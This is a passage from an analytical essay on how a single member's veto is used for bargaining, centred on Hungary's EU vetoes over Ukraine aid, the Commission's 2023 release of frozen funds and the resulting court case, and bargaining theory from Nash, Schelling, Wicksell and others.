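At the summit, Orbán opposed membership talks with Ukraine, which he said was not ready. The other 26 leaders wanted to start them. After several hours, Olaf Scholz, the German chancellor, reportedly suggested that Orbán leave the room for a while. He did, and the others agreed to open the talks. Leaving had the same effect as abstaining, because an absent leader raises no objection. Orbán then posted a video calling the decision bad and saying that Hungary wanted no part in it.

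Orbán let one decision pass but kept almost all of his power to prevent Ukraine from joining, because accession takes years and member states must agree unanimously at many points along the way. He told Hungarian radio the next morning that his government would have dozens more chances to stop the process, and it later blocked it.

The €50 billion was different, because Ukraine needed the money soon. The package was €33 billion in loans and €17 billion in grants over four years. Orbán vetoed it in the early hours of 15 December, along with the rest of a planned revision of the EU budget. In the same radio interview, he said Hungary wanted all the money it was owed, not just part of it.

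The second veto complicates the idea of a simple trade. If the Commission released €10.2 billion in return for Hungary's cooperation at the summit, it got half of what it needed. Perhaps Orbán gave up the less valuable of his two vetoes and kept the more valuable one to obtain the other €20 billion. Or perhaps there was no agreement, and he left the room because he did not want to stand alone against 26 governments on a decision he could obstruct later anyway. Both explanations fit what he did that night.

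### From veto to consent, December to February

Over the next seven weeks, the other 26 governments made it clear that Ukraine would get money with or without Hungary. They could act outside the EU budget, either by contributing directly or by guaranteeing loans. The Financial Times reported in December on one version, in which a group of states would provide guarantees for up to €20 billion. This was worse than the original plan because it would raise less, some national parliaments would have to approve the guarantees, and Ukraine would not have four years of assured funding. But it still reduced what Orbán could demand in return for his consent. Since Ukraine would get money anyway, a second veto would have caused the others some delay and trouble and gained Hungary nothing.

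On 28 January the Financial Times described a paper in which an official in the Council's secretariat outlined how other leaders could respond if Orbán vetoed the aid again. They could announce that Hungary would get no more EU money, which would scare off investors and weaken its currency. EU officials replied that the paper was a background note on the Hungarian economy, not a plan, and the Hungarian government said it would not give in to blackmail. The paper still reminded investors how much Hungary depended on EU funds.

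There was also talk of taking away Hungary's vote. Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union allows this only after all the other national leaders agree that a member state is seriously and persistently violating the EU's values. On 18 January the European Parliament called on the leaders to consider whether Hungary was doing so. The threat was weak, because any of the other 26 leaders could block it, and Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, had already said he would not support punishing Hungary. The subject was still unwelcome to Orbán, because his protection now depended on Fico staying in office and keeping his word.

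Shortly before the leaders met again, Hungary offered to accept the full package through the EU budget if they voted on it every year, but the other leaders refused. Each vote would have required unanimity, so Orbán could have used his veto to bargain again every year until 2027.

On 1 February, after a short meeting with a few of the most powerful leaders, Orbán accepted the €50 billion. In return he obtained three additions to the summit's written conclusions:

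- The leaders would hold a debate each year on how the aid was working.
- "If needed", they would ask the Commission after two years to propose a review.
- They restated their own conclusions of December 2020 on how the EU should apply its rules for protecting the budget, which call for fair and proportionate treatment of member states.

None of this gave Hungary a way to stop the payments. The leaders can debate the aid without voting on it. A request for a review would need consensus, so Orbán could not trigger one alone. The third addition repeated existing text. Orbán presented the result at home as a control mechanism and a guarantee that Hungary's own EU funds would not end up in Ukraine. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, denied that Hungary had received any gift, and the published text supports him. The February deal released none of the money still frozen.

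It is hard to say which kind of pressure mattered most, because they all came at once and Orbán never admitted that any of them swayed him. The plan to go ahead without Hungary was probably the most important. It was the only one the other member states could carry out without unanimity and without damaging any country's economy, and it explains why Orbán settled for wording that gave him so little.

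### Did the veto produce the €10.2 billion?

The December release is therefore the only large concession Hungary may have won. International IDEA (2023), an intergovernmental organisation that monitors democracy, reported at the time that some observers considered the money part of the negotiations over Ukraine. It also reported that the Commission maintained it was responding to Hungary's judicial reform, as its procedures required.

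The Commission defends the timing of its decision partly by citing a legal deadline. When a government reports that it has met an enabling condition, the Commission has three months to assess whether it has. Hungary reported on 18 July 2023, and the Commission then asked for several clarifications, according to the Commission's press release as republished by IEU Monitoring. The Commission therefore owed Hungary an answer and could not lawfully delay it just because a summit was approaching.

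The three-month deadline does not explain why the Commission decided on 13 December. The period began on 18 July and would have ended on 18 October, eight weeks before the decision. The Commission's questions may have extended it, but Parliament later argued in court that nothing obliged the Commission to finish by 13 December. Another deadline fell on 15 December, but it applied to the yearly review of the €6.3 billion suspension. The Commission met it by leaving the suspension in place.

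The limited size of the release is a better argument for the Commission. Orbán wanted €30 billion and got access to about a third of it. That amount corresponded to the one area in which Hungary had passed the laws the EU had asked for. The Commission kept the rest blocked, even on the eve of a summit at which Orbán could do a lot of damage. If it was buying his consent, it used only money it had a legal justification for releasing.

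Whether the money was a concession depends on what the Commission would have done if Hungary had held no veto. It might have waited until January, checked that the new judicial council was working, and then released the same €10.2 billion. In that case Orbán's veto only got Hungary the money a few weeks earlier. But if the Commission had looked more closely, it might have found that the reform fell short and kept the money blocked for years, which would make the veto worth billions. The answer depends largely on whether Hungary had met the conditions, a question the EU's Court of Justice has to decide.

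### Parliament takes the Commission to court

The European Parliament can ask the Court of Justice to annul a release of funds, though it cannot veto one. In March 2024 its president, Roberta Metsola, told the group leaders that she would bring the case (De La Feld, 2024, *European Parliament will take the Eu Commission to court*). The Commission answered that it had "acted in full compliance with EU law". Parliament filed Case C-225/24 on 25 March, and Hungary joined in support of the Commission, which had earlier frozen Hungary's funds.

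Parliament claimed, first, that the Commission had misapplied the law and made obvious errors in judging the reforms; second, that it had failed to give reasons; and third, that it had misused its powers. In EU law, misusing a power means using it for a purpose other than the one it exists for. Only the third claim concerned a trade over Ukraine.

The judges heard the case on 14 October 2025. Freund (2025), in *Hearing at the European Court of Justice begins*, described the issue as whether Ursula von der Leyen's Commission had used EU funds to buy Orbán's approval. On 12 February 2026, Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta proposed annulling the release (Court of Justice of the EU, *Advocate General’s Opinion in Case C-225/24*, 2026). Advocates general are independent legal advisers who give their opinions before the judges decide, and the judges need not follow them.

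According to extracts reproduced in the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-225/24 / Opinion* (2026), she reasoned that the Commission has some freedom when it first sets conditions for a country but, in principle, none when it later checks whether the country has met them. It may still allow for events that it could not have foreseen, and release money even if some requirement is not completely met. But it must then explain why the EU's finances are still safe, because otherwise no court can review its decision.

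The Commission's 2022 decisions required Hungary to bring the reforms into force and apply them. Ćapeta found that the Commission had released the funds before all the reforms were in force or being applied, and had not explained why. She also found that it had not properly assessed the independence of the Kúria, judicial appointments of Constitutional Court members, or whether judges could now freely refer questions to the EU court.

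In response to some of these points, the Commission argued that the reform law was in force by December 2023 and that a nine-month transition period affected only management and organisation. It said the National Judicial Council could already use its new powers and that the elections to the council were a marginal matter. It also said it was not obliged to demand a new points system for judges by a particular date, because it had never set a deadline. These arguments did not appear in the decision itself, and might have persuaded Ćapeta more if they had.

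A new Hungarian law made the Commission's failure to give reasons look worse. On 12 December 2023, the day before the Commission released the money, Hungary's parliament passed an act on the "protection of national sovereignty". The European Parliament's lawyers argued that the act could undermine the judicial reform. The Commission replied that nobody had shown any connection between the act and the courts. It confirmed at the hearing that it had known about the act in 2023, but Ćapeta noted that its decision contained no sign that it had considered the act. She did, however, dismiss the European Parliament's complaint that the Kúria's president could stay in office indefinitely if the National Assembly failed to elect a successor as "unduly hypothetical".

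### The evidence of a trade

On the misuse of powers, Ćapeta sided with the Commission. Parliament claimed that the Commission gave its favourable assessment in exchange for Orbán's decision to leave the room. It had not been able to examine the letters that the Commission and Hungary exchanged from 11 to 13 December, so it relied on circumstantial evidence. The extracts from the Opinion list the following:

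- Orbán had repeatedly linked funding for Ukraine to Hungary's blocked money.
- Social media posts showed him leaving during the decision on Ukraine.
- A member of the Commission had made statements that Parliament thought supported its claim.
- The Commission had drafted its decision only in English.
- It made a payment to Hungary on 27 December, when its offices are closed.
- It had no duty to decide by 13 December, and did not explain why it had not waited for the reforms to apply.

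Orbán's statements are good evidence of what he wanted, but the case was about the Commission's motives. The drafting of the decision in one language and the payment during the holidays suggest that the Commission was in a hurry. It might have hurried because it had struck a deal, because it hoped a friendly gesture would improve the mood at a difficult summit, or because it was late with an answer it had owed since October. The late answer is the most telling, since it removes the most obvious innocent explanation for the date, but it does not prove an exchange. Ćapeta concluded that the claim was not sufficiently substantiated.

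She proposed rejecting the claim for lack of evidence, which is narrower than finding that no trade took place. Parliament had not seen the letters that might have settled the matter. If the Commission released the money before Hungary had met the conditions and gave no reason, as she argued in the other half of her Opinion, then the legal explanation for the timing fails and the summit becomes a more plausible one. Most likely the reform determined which money the Commission could release, and the summit influenced when it did so and how strictly it checked. No one has shown that Orbán promised anything in return.

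The Court had apparently not given its judgment by early December 2026. In late August, eucrim's *Case C-225/24*, a case page kept by a journal on European criminal law, showed only the application and the Opinion. According to Freund (2026), Hungary could have to repay billions of euros if the judges follow Ćapeta. The judges could annul the decision for lack of reasons without addressing a bargain over Ukraine, so the judgment may not settle why the funds were released.

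### The rest of the money, released in 2026

Orbán kept using his veto after February 2024, but the Council's anti-corruption suspension remained in place after he left office. Under EU rules, a country permanently loses funds that it leaves unused for too long. By 2026 Hungary had lost about €2.1 billion of the suspended €6.3 billion this way, with about €1 billion lapsing at the end of 2024 and again at the end of 2025. These were the losses Orbán had most reason to prevent, which suggests that a veto could not reliably unlock funds.

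Péter Magyar became prime minister in May 2026, after Orbán's 16 years in office. On 29 May, he and von der Leyen announced an agreement to unlock €16.4 billion, Newsday (2026) reported. According to Radio Moldova's *EU unblocks €16.4bn for Hungary as rule of law improves*, this included €10 billion from the recovery fund and €4.2 billion in cohesion funds, with another €2.2 billion in cohesion funds to follow in stages.

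The new government still had to meet conditions, Gaal (2026) stressed the next day in *What Hungary must do to receive EU funds frozen under Orban*. The 27 super milestones remained, and Hungary could lose part of the recovery money if it missed any. Among other things, it had to strengthen its Integrity Authority, change its procurement rules, and join the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which investigates fraud against the EU budget. Euronews reported that Hungary was still waiting for "guarantees" about minority rights in Ukraine. The Commission had therefore agreed to release the money before Hungary had consented to Ukraine's next steps.

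Hungary formally notified the Commission on 9 September that it had dealt with the corruption risks, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Hungary meets EU rule-of-law parameters* (2026). The Commission proposed lifting the suspension two weeks later. On 13 October the Council ended the measures it had imposed in 2022, which freed the €4.2 billion and restored Hungary's access to the Erasmus+ exchange programme and the Horizon Europe research fund, according to Euronews' *EU ends anti-corruption funding curbs on Hungary, freeing €4.2bn* (2026).

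Politics may have helped Magyar too. The Commission was glad to see Orbán go, and the recovery fund was due to close at the end of 2026, so both sides had a reason to act quickly. But Freund, one of the Commission's harshest critics, also thought Hungary had earned the money this time. Freund had helped to start the lawsuit over the 2023 release, and visited Budapest with two other members of Parliament in the autumn. Freund (2026), in *Ungarn erfüllt Bedingungen für Freigabe von EU-Milliarden*, reported that the new laws largely met the conditions, although it was not yet clear how they would work in practice.

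On 20 November the Commission found that Hungary had met all but one of the conditions for the full €10 billion from the recovery fund. Officials expected the deduction for the unmet condition to be "minimal", according to Euronews' *Commission partially clears Hungary’s €10bn cash on rule of law* (2026). The recovery money and the €4.2 billion from October came to about €14 billion, about €4 billion more than the Commission had made available to Orbán on the eve of the 2023 summit.

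## The view that a lone veto will be sold

On one view of vetoes, if a group cannot act without one member's consent, that member can demand a concession in return and will eventually realize this. On this view, it was not unusual for Tuberville to block officers even though he promised to support many of them, or for Orbán's government to tie its consent on Ukraine to unrelated money. The argument depends on what each side loses if they fail to agree, so it is possible to estimate how large the concession should be. It does not assume that the member is greedy or dishonest.

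### What consent should cost

The usual starting point is *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950). Nash considered two people who could both gain by cooperating but had to agree on how to share the gain. He measured each person's gain relative to what they would have without an agreement, and set out three conditions for a reasonable bargain. No other available bargain should be better for both. Two people in identical positions should gain equally. Removing options they would not have chosen anyway should not change the result. The only bargain that meets all three conditions is the one that maximizes the product of the two gains. If the two can pay each other in money, each makes the same profit.

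Four quantities are enough to apply this to a veto:

- *V* is what the others gain if the measure passes.
- *h* is the harm that approving it does to the blocker.
- *k* is what holding out costs the blocker, for instance in lost goodwill.
- *c* is what a way round would cost the others, and is less than *V*.

Suppose first that the others have no way round. They will pay at most *V*, because above that they would rather drop the measure. The blocker will accept no less than *h* − *k*, since it wants compensation for the harm but saves the cost of holding out. If *h* − *k* is more than *V*, no price suits both sides and the measure fails. Otherwise an equal split of the gains puts the price halfway between the two limits:

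price = (*V* + *h* − *k*) / 2

With a way round, the others will pay at most *c*. The measure will also pass whatever the blocker does, so the blocker suffers the harm with or without a deal and cannot charge for it. Its lower limit is now −*k*, and *h* drops out:

price = (*c* − *k*) / 2

If *k* is greater than *c*, the price is nothing, and the blocker does best to give way.

In an illustrative case, the blocker has no objection to the measure (*h* = 0), the measure is worth *V* = 100 to the others, and the blocker loses *k* = 10 in a deadlock. The price is 45. Both sides are then 55 better off than in a deadlock, because the others keep 55 of their 100 and the blocker receives 45 and avoids losing 10. This price maximizes the product of the two gains, which is 3,025 here but would be only 2,800 at a price of 60. If the others have a way round the blocker that costs 20, the price falls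 to 5.

| The blocker | Price with no way round | Price if a way round costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Has no objection; holding out costs it 10 | 45 | 5 |
| Would suffer harm of 60; holding out costs it 10 | 75 | 5 |
| Has no objection; holding out costs it 40 | 30 | 0 |
| Has no objection; *gains* 20 by holding out | 60 | 20 |

The blocker in the second row has a real grievance, since the measure would harm it by 60. If the other members cannot bypass its veto, it receives 75, which more than covers that harm. If they can, it receives 5 and ends up 55 worse off than if nobody had proposed the measure. Defenders of unanimity want to prevent this kind of loss.

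The last row describes a politician who wins votes at home by refusing. In the New York Times article *Hungary plays the spoiler in Europe, as Orban seeks votes at home* (2026), Zselyke Csaky of the Centre for European Reform said that Orbán had always used his veto as a bargaining chip, but that domestic politics now mattered more because his party was doing badly before an election. For such a blocker, *k* is negative. If the blocker gained more than 20 from the fight, the others would do better to work around the veto than to pay.

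### Consent to something the blocker does not mind

In the first row, the blocker is paid 45 not to obstruct a measure it does not mind. Here the view departs from the best-known theory of vetoes in political science. In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, Tsebelis (1995) defined veto players as the people or groups whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. He argued that change becomes harder as their number grows and their positions move apart. In *Veto Players* (Tsebelis, 2002), he assumed that each will accept only what it prefers to the status quo. On that assumption, a blocker that does not mind the measure and loses 10 by refusing would have no reason to refuse.

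Tsebelis knew that people sometimes get something for their consent, such as a promise on another issue. In a footnote, he excluded such cases because allowing them makes almost any outcome acceptable to somebody and systematic analysis impossible. His warning is fair, because anyone who believes that all consent can be won with concessions can explain every veto afterwards, whether or not the blocker received any.

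The price formulas are easier to prove wrong, but they depend on strong assumptions. Nash assumed two equally skilled bargainers who fully know each other's preferences. In a real dispute nobody knows *V* or *k* precisely, and both sides have reasons to misstate them. In the first example, any price between nothing and 100 would leave both sides better off than deadlock, and 45 is just the result if neither has an advantage. The formulas are more reliable about what raises or lowers the price than about the exact amount. A blocker can demand more when the others badly want the measure, and less when holding out hurts the blocker or the others have an easy alternative.

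### Public commitments and deadlines

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, asked how two sides settle on one price within such a range when each knows the other would retreat if it had to. He answered that a bargainer can win by giving up the freedom to retreat. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. A seller who knows about the bet can take $16,000 or lose the sale.

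Politicians can get a similar effect by making promises to their voters. Schelling noticed that national negotiators often stir up public opinion at home until they cannot concede anything. In the example, if a blocker could not survive politically on less than 90, the others would have to choose between a gain of 10 and no gain. In November 2023, Hungary's government sent its citizens a "national consultation". One question, quoted in *Taming of the shrews* (Kleine and Schramm, 2025), proposed that Hungary pay no more for Ukraine until it received "the money we are owed". The consultation made it more embarrassing for the government to settle for less, whether or not the government meant it as a bargaining move.

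The tactic is risky because both sides can commit to incompatible positions, and then neither gets anything. The payers can also use it. If they could convince the blocker that they would never pay, a blocker with no objection would save 10 by agreeing for free.

Deadlines help a blocker in two ways. First, they let the blocker leave the other side with what Schelling, borrowing from accident law, called the "last clear chance" to prevent failure. A legislature that attaches an unrelated clause to a bill at the end of its session leaves the president to sign the whole bill or lose it. A government that announces its refusal on the eve of a summit leaves the others to decide whether the measure fails. Second, a deadline gives the others less time to prepare a way around the refusal. The same refusal might be worth 5 if made three months before a vote and 45 if made the night before.

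The EU has to renew its sanctions on Russia regularly, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that each renewal deadline gives Hungary, or any government that wants to copy it, an effective way to pressure the Commission. A deadline can also work against the blocker, as when some of Hungary's suspended funds lapsed.

### When every member is indispensable

The discussion so far has covered a single blocker, but under unanimity every member could ask for the same treatment. If three members each demanded 45 for a measure worth 100 to everyone else, the demands would total 135 and the measure would fail, even though smaller demands would have left everyone better off.

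*Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2024) builds Schelling's idea into a model of this problem. Three or more players have to divide a fixed sum. At the start of each round, each player announces the smallest share it will accept. With a known probability, the announcement binds the player for that round. Otherwise the player finds a loophole and can accept less. One player, chosen at random, then proposes a division, and the others vote. If they reject it, a new round begins, but a later agreement is worth less.

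When everyone has to agree, the model always has a stable outcome in which all the players make extreme demands and hope the others will find loopholes in their own commitments. Agreement is delayed if too many of those demands turn out to be binding. If commitments seldom hold, every stable outcome of the kind the two economists studied carries some risk of delay. Players do not keep their demands moderate in that case, because one who demands more has a good chance of collecting what the others give up. The risk of delay also rises with the number of players. An earlier version of the work, *Commitment and conflict in multilateral bargaining*, suggested that long gaps between rounds make the losses worse, which matters for a body like the European Council, whose regular summits are months apart.

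The delay disappears if the rule requires all but one of the players to agree, rather than all of them. The proposer can then leave out whoever demands the most, so the players compete to be included by demanding less. In a body of 27 members, requiring 26 votes instead of 27 means that no single member can hold up the rest, so each has much less power to extract concessions.

This is the best theoretical support for the view, though the model covers only part of the problem. Miettinen and Vanberg's players are dividing money, and none of them objects to the project itself. A member left out by the others gets nothing, which is a good result if it was bluffing and a bad one if the decision really hurts it. Buchanan and Tullock had earlier described a similar trade-off between the time and effort of reaching decisions and the harm decisions do to those who lose the vote.

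### Why linkage raises the price

Senators and governments cannot normally pay one another cash for votes. Nash also considered people without money. In his example, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. Linkage lets politicians barter in the same way, by trading a decision on one matter for consent on another. Without it, the others might be willing to give up 45 for consent but have nothing to offer.

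Linkage can also change who bears a cost, as Schelling showed with an example of two projects. One person has to do all the work on each project, which costs 3 and is worth 2 to A and 4 to B. Neither project is worth its cost to A, so if they discuss the projects separately, B does both at a cost of 6 and A benefits for free. But B can offer to do one if A does the other, and threaten to do neither if A refuses. A should accept, because A would then get benefits worth 4 for a cost of 3, and B's cost would fall from 6 to 3.

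A blocker can also use linkage, in which it uses its veto on one matter to win a concession on another where it has no veto. The size of the concession depends on how much the others want the blocked measure, regardless of how important the blocker's own demand is. On a measure worth only 10 to the others, the blocker in the first example would get nothing. If it attached the same demand to a measure worth 100, it could get a concession that reduces their gain by as much as 45. A blocker therefore does better by waiting for a measure the others badly want. Hungary, for example, had no vote on the release of its cohesion funds but had a veto over aid to Ukraine. Euronews reports that governments that use their vetoes as leverage have mostly wanted progress on frozen EU funds and rule-of-law disputes.

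The practice is much older than Orbán's disputes with Brussels. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, observed that most of the well-publicised linkages of their day looked like attempts to extend bargaining or veto power from one area into others. They also argued that linkage can help countries reach more agreements that benefit all of them. Schelling similarly argued that when unanimity is required, measures often have a chance only as part of a package.

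In Verfassungsblog's *A Deal Is a Deal* (2026), the political scientist Lucas Schramm tries to distinguish package deals from hold-ups. He accepts hard bargaining over the matter under discussion, and package deals on connected issues, but not the use of a veto to extract concessions on something unrelated. Victor Loxen objected in a comment below the article that connecting unconnected matters is the core business of politics. Loxen has a point, because plenty of fair bargains combine unrelated matters. A better test is whether the member would object to the measure if nobody were offering anything for its consent. Hungary does badly by both tests, because in March 2026 it blocked a €90 billion loan to Ukraine over an oil pipeline dispute, although the loan's terms already spared it any financial liability. Most cases are harder to judge, since only the member knows whether it would object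 without an offer.

### Why one payment invites another demand

Once a blocker has received 45, everyone in the group knows that the other members would rather make concessions than wait, and roughly how much they will concede. Schelling described how people who will negotiate with each other again have to protect their reputations, because anyone who gives way now can expect tougher demands next time.

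Several observers think that concessions to Hungary encouraged it to demand more. Daniel Hegedus of the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, said in the Kyiv Independent's *EU unblocks 10 billion euros for Hungary* (2023) that Orbán saw his extortion succeed, "so he came back for more". Schramm describes 26 leaders accommodating one government, which then uses this as leverage in the next dispute. In *Vetoes from illiberal member states threaten the EU*, Müller (2025) worried more about imitators and described Hungary's record as a roadmap for other authoritarian politicians.

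The evidence that payment caused the later demands is weaker than these statements suggest. Kleine and Schramm write that Orbán was "apparently emboldened" by an earlier concession when Charles Michel, the European Council's president, visited Budapest on 27 November 2023. They seem to mean the €10.2 billion, but the Commission did not release it until 13 December. The smaller concession of December 2022, or the expectation of the next one, might still have encouraged him. But Hungary had billions of euros frozen throughout, so its government would probably have kept asking even if its first attempt had failed.

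### The others can refuse

The members asked to pay also have reputations, and protecting those can justify losing a measure. In the example, if the others refuse to pay 45 for a measure worth 100 to them, they end up 55 worse off than if they had paid. Each later demand that the refusal prevents saves them 45, so if it prevents two, they are ahead by 35.

A large group should be good at refusing a lone member's demands. Schelling thought the advantage lay with whoever could point to many other negotiations that a concession would spoil, as in the excuse "If I did it for you I'd have to do it for everyone else." A council of 27 governments can say that truthfully, but it should say it early, because once the blocker has made a public commitment, it is too late for the others to deter it by being stubborn.

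Groups can also make themselves unable to grant concessions. Schelling compared this to the secret ballot, which protects voters from threats because they cannot prove how they voted. Trade negotiators whose instructions cover only cheese and cars are similarly protected from threats about other tariffs. If the European Commission could release frozen funds only when a country had met its conditions, it could not trade those funds for the country's vote. Advocate General Ćapeta's Opinion would bring the Commission closer to that position if the judges agree with her, because it leaves the Commission very little discretion when deciding whether to release funds.

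Defenders of the view reply that a group does not behave like one person. A deadlock hurts the leaders now in office, while much of the benefit of a reputation for firmness goes to their successors. Kleine and Schramm regard keeping a united front as the main difficulty. They describe an unwritten rule in the European Council that leaders help colleagues who are in trouble at home and expect similar help later. The rule makes agreement possible among 27 governments, but a leader can exploit it by exaggerating his troubles, which the others cannot easily check.

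Kleine and Schramm found that the leaders united against Orbán once critical press coverage had made it politically damaging at home to keep accommodating him. In February 2024 they gave him some additional wording and no money. So refusal can work, at least when the other leaders have prepared a way around the veto and voters are watching. The study doesn't establish how often it works, because Kleine and Schramm designed it as a plausibility probe and chose two cases, Orbán's and the British prime minister David Cameron's, in which the other leaders did eventually unite.

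### Members who do not charge

All 27 EU governments have the same veto, but according to Kleine and Schramm, Hungary has used its own more than ten times as often as the average member. This disparity is evidence against the view that anyone with an indispensable vote will learn to sell it.

Other governments no doubt sometimes get their concessions earlier, while officials are still drafting, and never need to vote no, but nobody outside the room can count those cases. The losses from holding out explain more. A government that will need its colleagues' help next month loses a lot by blocking them today, and in the first example the price falls to nothing if *k* reaches 100. Orbán had already used up most of his colleagues' goodwill, so he had less to lose from another refusal than, say, the Dutch prime minister would have had. The claim that anyone will sell a veto is therefore too broad,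 but it fits members who have little to lose by holding out.

Other blockers act on principle and will refuse any offer. If a blocker believes approval would do it 150 of harm, the others' 100 cannot buy its consent. But Schelling argued that principles also make excellent bargaining positions. A union that insists on $2.07½ an hour looks arbitrary, and everyone expects it to take a little less. If it bases the same figure on a principle, such as matching the cost of living, it cannot retreat without discrediting the principle. The other side may then be unable to tell whether the principle is sincere or an opening bid.

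A blocker can also hold a sincere conviction and still sell its consent. Tuberville seems to have meant what he said about abortion, but his conviction was about the policy he wanted ended in return for his consent. He had no comparable objection to the officers, so *h* was close to zero for most of the promotions. His sincerity probably made a bargain harder to reach, because he was asking for one particular concession and the Democrats supported the policy.

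Schelling advised helping the blocker in such cases find an excuse to retreat, ideally a new reading of the original demand that makes the retreat look consistent. The yearly debate on aid to Ukraine gave Orbán one. Tuberville had made an excuse hard to find by naming only two ways to end his hold.

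## The view that a lone veto protects the outvoted

Defenders of unanimity argue that majority rule routinely imposes measures on people who would really be hurt by them, and that a veto prevents this. In the price formulas, a blocker who stood to lose 60 ended up 55 worse off once the others could bypass its veto. Defenders see anything such a blocker receives for its consent as compensation.

### Wicksell on taxing people for what others want

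The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell made this argument about taxes in 1896. He called it a "blatant injustice" to make people pay for an activity that does nothing for them or even works against them (quoted in DBx 2017, on the blog Cafe Hayek). Parliaments usually decided separately what to spend and whom to tax. Wicksell wanted them to vote on each project together with a plan for sharing its cost, and to require everyone's agreement.

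Suppose ten taxpayers vote on a bridge that costs 120, or 12 each. Six live near the river and value the bridge at 15 each, while the other four would never use it. Under majority rule, the six approve the bridge and gain 3 each, and the four lose 12 each. The bridge is worth 90 in total and costs 120, so the group loses 30.

If all ten must agree, the six have to pay for the bridge themselves, at 20 each, and they drop the idea. If they valued it at 25 each, they would pay, and the other four would have no reason to object because the bridge would cost them nothing. Wicksell concluded that any project worth more than its cost has some division of the cost that everybody could approve. He took failure to find one as proof that the project is not worth doing, according to Thomas (2023), in *Knut Wicksell*.

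That last step does not always follow, because the four might refuse a free bridge in the hope of getting a share of the neighbours' gain, and the vote would then fail although the bridge was worth building. Thomas lists obstruction by a minority with a veto among the injustices that worried Wicksell, and Wicksell later settled for a majority of three quarters or seven eighths, according to Libertarianism.org's entry *Wicksell, Knut (1851-1926)*. In a council of 27, seven eighths means 24 votes, so Hungary would have needed three allies to block anything.

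Wicksell expected his voting rule to let governments do more, because people would stop fighting useful projects once they knew nobody could overcharge them. But he also favoured confiscatory inheritance taxes, which rich heirs would presumably have vetoed, since a rule that protects everyone from new burdens also protects those who benefit from existing arrangements.

### Buchanan and Tullock's trade-off

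The American economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock built a general theory from the same two concerns in their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. They imagined someone choosing a voting rule before knowing which side of future votes he would be on. As they explain in Econlib's *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of the book, he has to weigh two costs:

- The harm he expects from decisions that go against him. This falls as the rule requires more people to agree, and reaches zero under unanimity, because he can then refuse anything that hurts him.
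- The cost of reaching decisions, including the value of agreements that the group never reaches. This rises with the number who must agree, and it rises steeply near unanimity, where each member's consent becomes indispensable and it pays to be stubborn.

If *K* of the *N* members must agree, he should choose the *K* that minimizes the sum of the two costs. The best *K* depends on how badly a decision could hurt him. The illustrative figures below are for a group of ten.

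| Votes needed | Cost of deciding | Harm from road repairs | Total | Harm from changes to property rights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 300 | 300 |
| 6 | 10 | 40 | 50 | 250 | 260 |
| 8 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 220 | 240 |
| 9 | 40 | 10 | 50 | 180 | 220 |
| 10 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

For road repairs, a voter does best with a rule requiring eight votes. For changes to property rights, he should insist on unanimity, even though reaching any decision will take a lot of time and effort. The EU's division between majority voting and unanimity roughly follows this pattern.

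However, the theory includes only the burdens on members. When Hungary delayed aid to Ukraine, much of the burden fell on Ukrainians, who had no vote.

Buchanan and Tullock also describe a compromise in Econlib's *The Costs of Decision-Making*: in some American towns, 20 percent of the property owners in an area could block a change in how a neighbour may use his land. A group with a shared grievance could therefore protect itself, but a single owner could not block the change to extract a large payment. Like Wicksell's seven-eighths majority, the rule gives a veto to a minority but not to an individual. The case for a lone veto therefore depends on members whose situation is so unusual that they would find no allies.

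### Calhoun's concurrent majority

John C. Calhoun, a senator from South Carolina and vice president of the United States, defended a veto for minorities half a century before Wicksell. In *Union and Liberty*, a collection of his political writings, he distinguishes the numerical majority, found by counting votes as though the whole country had a single interest, from the concurrent majority, which requires the consent of each major interest. That requirement gives each interest a veto over the others, which Calhoun called a negative. He thought that written limits on government would not protect a minority, because the majority would interpret them.

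Calhoun expected critics to say that such a government could never decide anything. He answered that necessity would force a compromise, as it does with twelve jurors who must agree on a verdict. His most extreme example was Poland, where any member of the legislature could defeat a bill and cancel everything else passed in that session. The system lasted more than two centuries, but Calhoun admitted that it eventually helped to destroy the country, because powerful neighbours could exploit the requirement of consent to control the election of its kings.

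Calhoun's argument that necessity forces compromise works only when deadlock hurts everyone badly. He assumed that if the interests failed to agree, government would stop and anarchy would follow. A senator who holds up promotions doesn't face that threat, and neither does a government that delays aid to another country, so both can wait much longer than a juror who wants to go home.

Calhoun's purpose was to protect slavery. According to the introduction to a university edition of his *Discourse On The Constitution and Government*, his theory in practice meant giving southern states a veto over any attempt to regulate slavery. Enslaved people had the greatest interest in the question, but he gave them no veto. He also dismissed as false the idea that all men are born free and equal. A veto protects whatever its holder already has, which in the South included ownership of other people, though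 this history does not refute every argument for a minority veto.

### The Luxembourg compromise

France forced a similar argument on the European Economic Community, the EU's predecessor, in 1965. The Community had six members and was due to begin deciding more matters by qualified majority in January 1966. France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A proposal needed 12 of these 17 votes to pass. The other five members had 13, so they could outvote France.

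President Charles de Gaulle feared that the other member states would use majority voting against the common agricultural policy, which France had struggled to persuade them to accept. He also opposed giving the Commission and the European Parliament more influence over the budget. On 1 July 1965 France recalled its representative and began a six-month boycott of the Council, according to CVCE's *The Luxembourg Compromise (January 1966)*, a history by a research centre on European integration.

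The six governments ended the boycott at a meeting in Luxembourg on 29 January 1966. They agreed that when "very important interests" were at stake, ministers would try for a reasonable time to find a solution acceptable to all. France added that the discussion would have to continue until everyone agreed. The other five did not accept this, and the governments recorded in the text that they differed on what to do if they could not agree. According to Die Welt's *Compromise in Luxembourg* (1966), all six also promised to settle several farming questions by common consent, including the prices of milk, beef and sugar. This gave France specific protection for the policy it had most feared losing.

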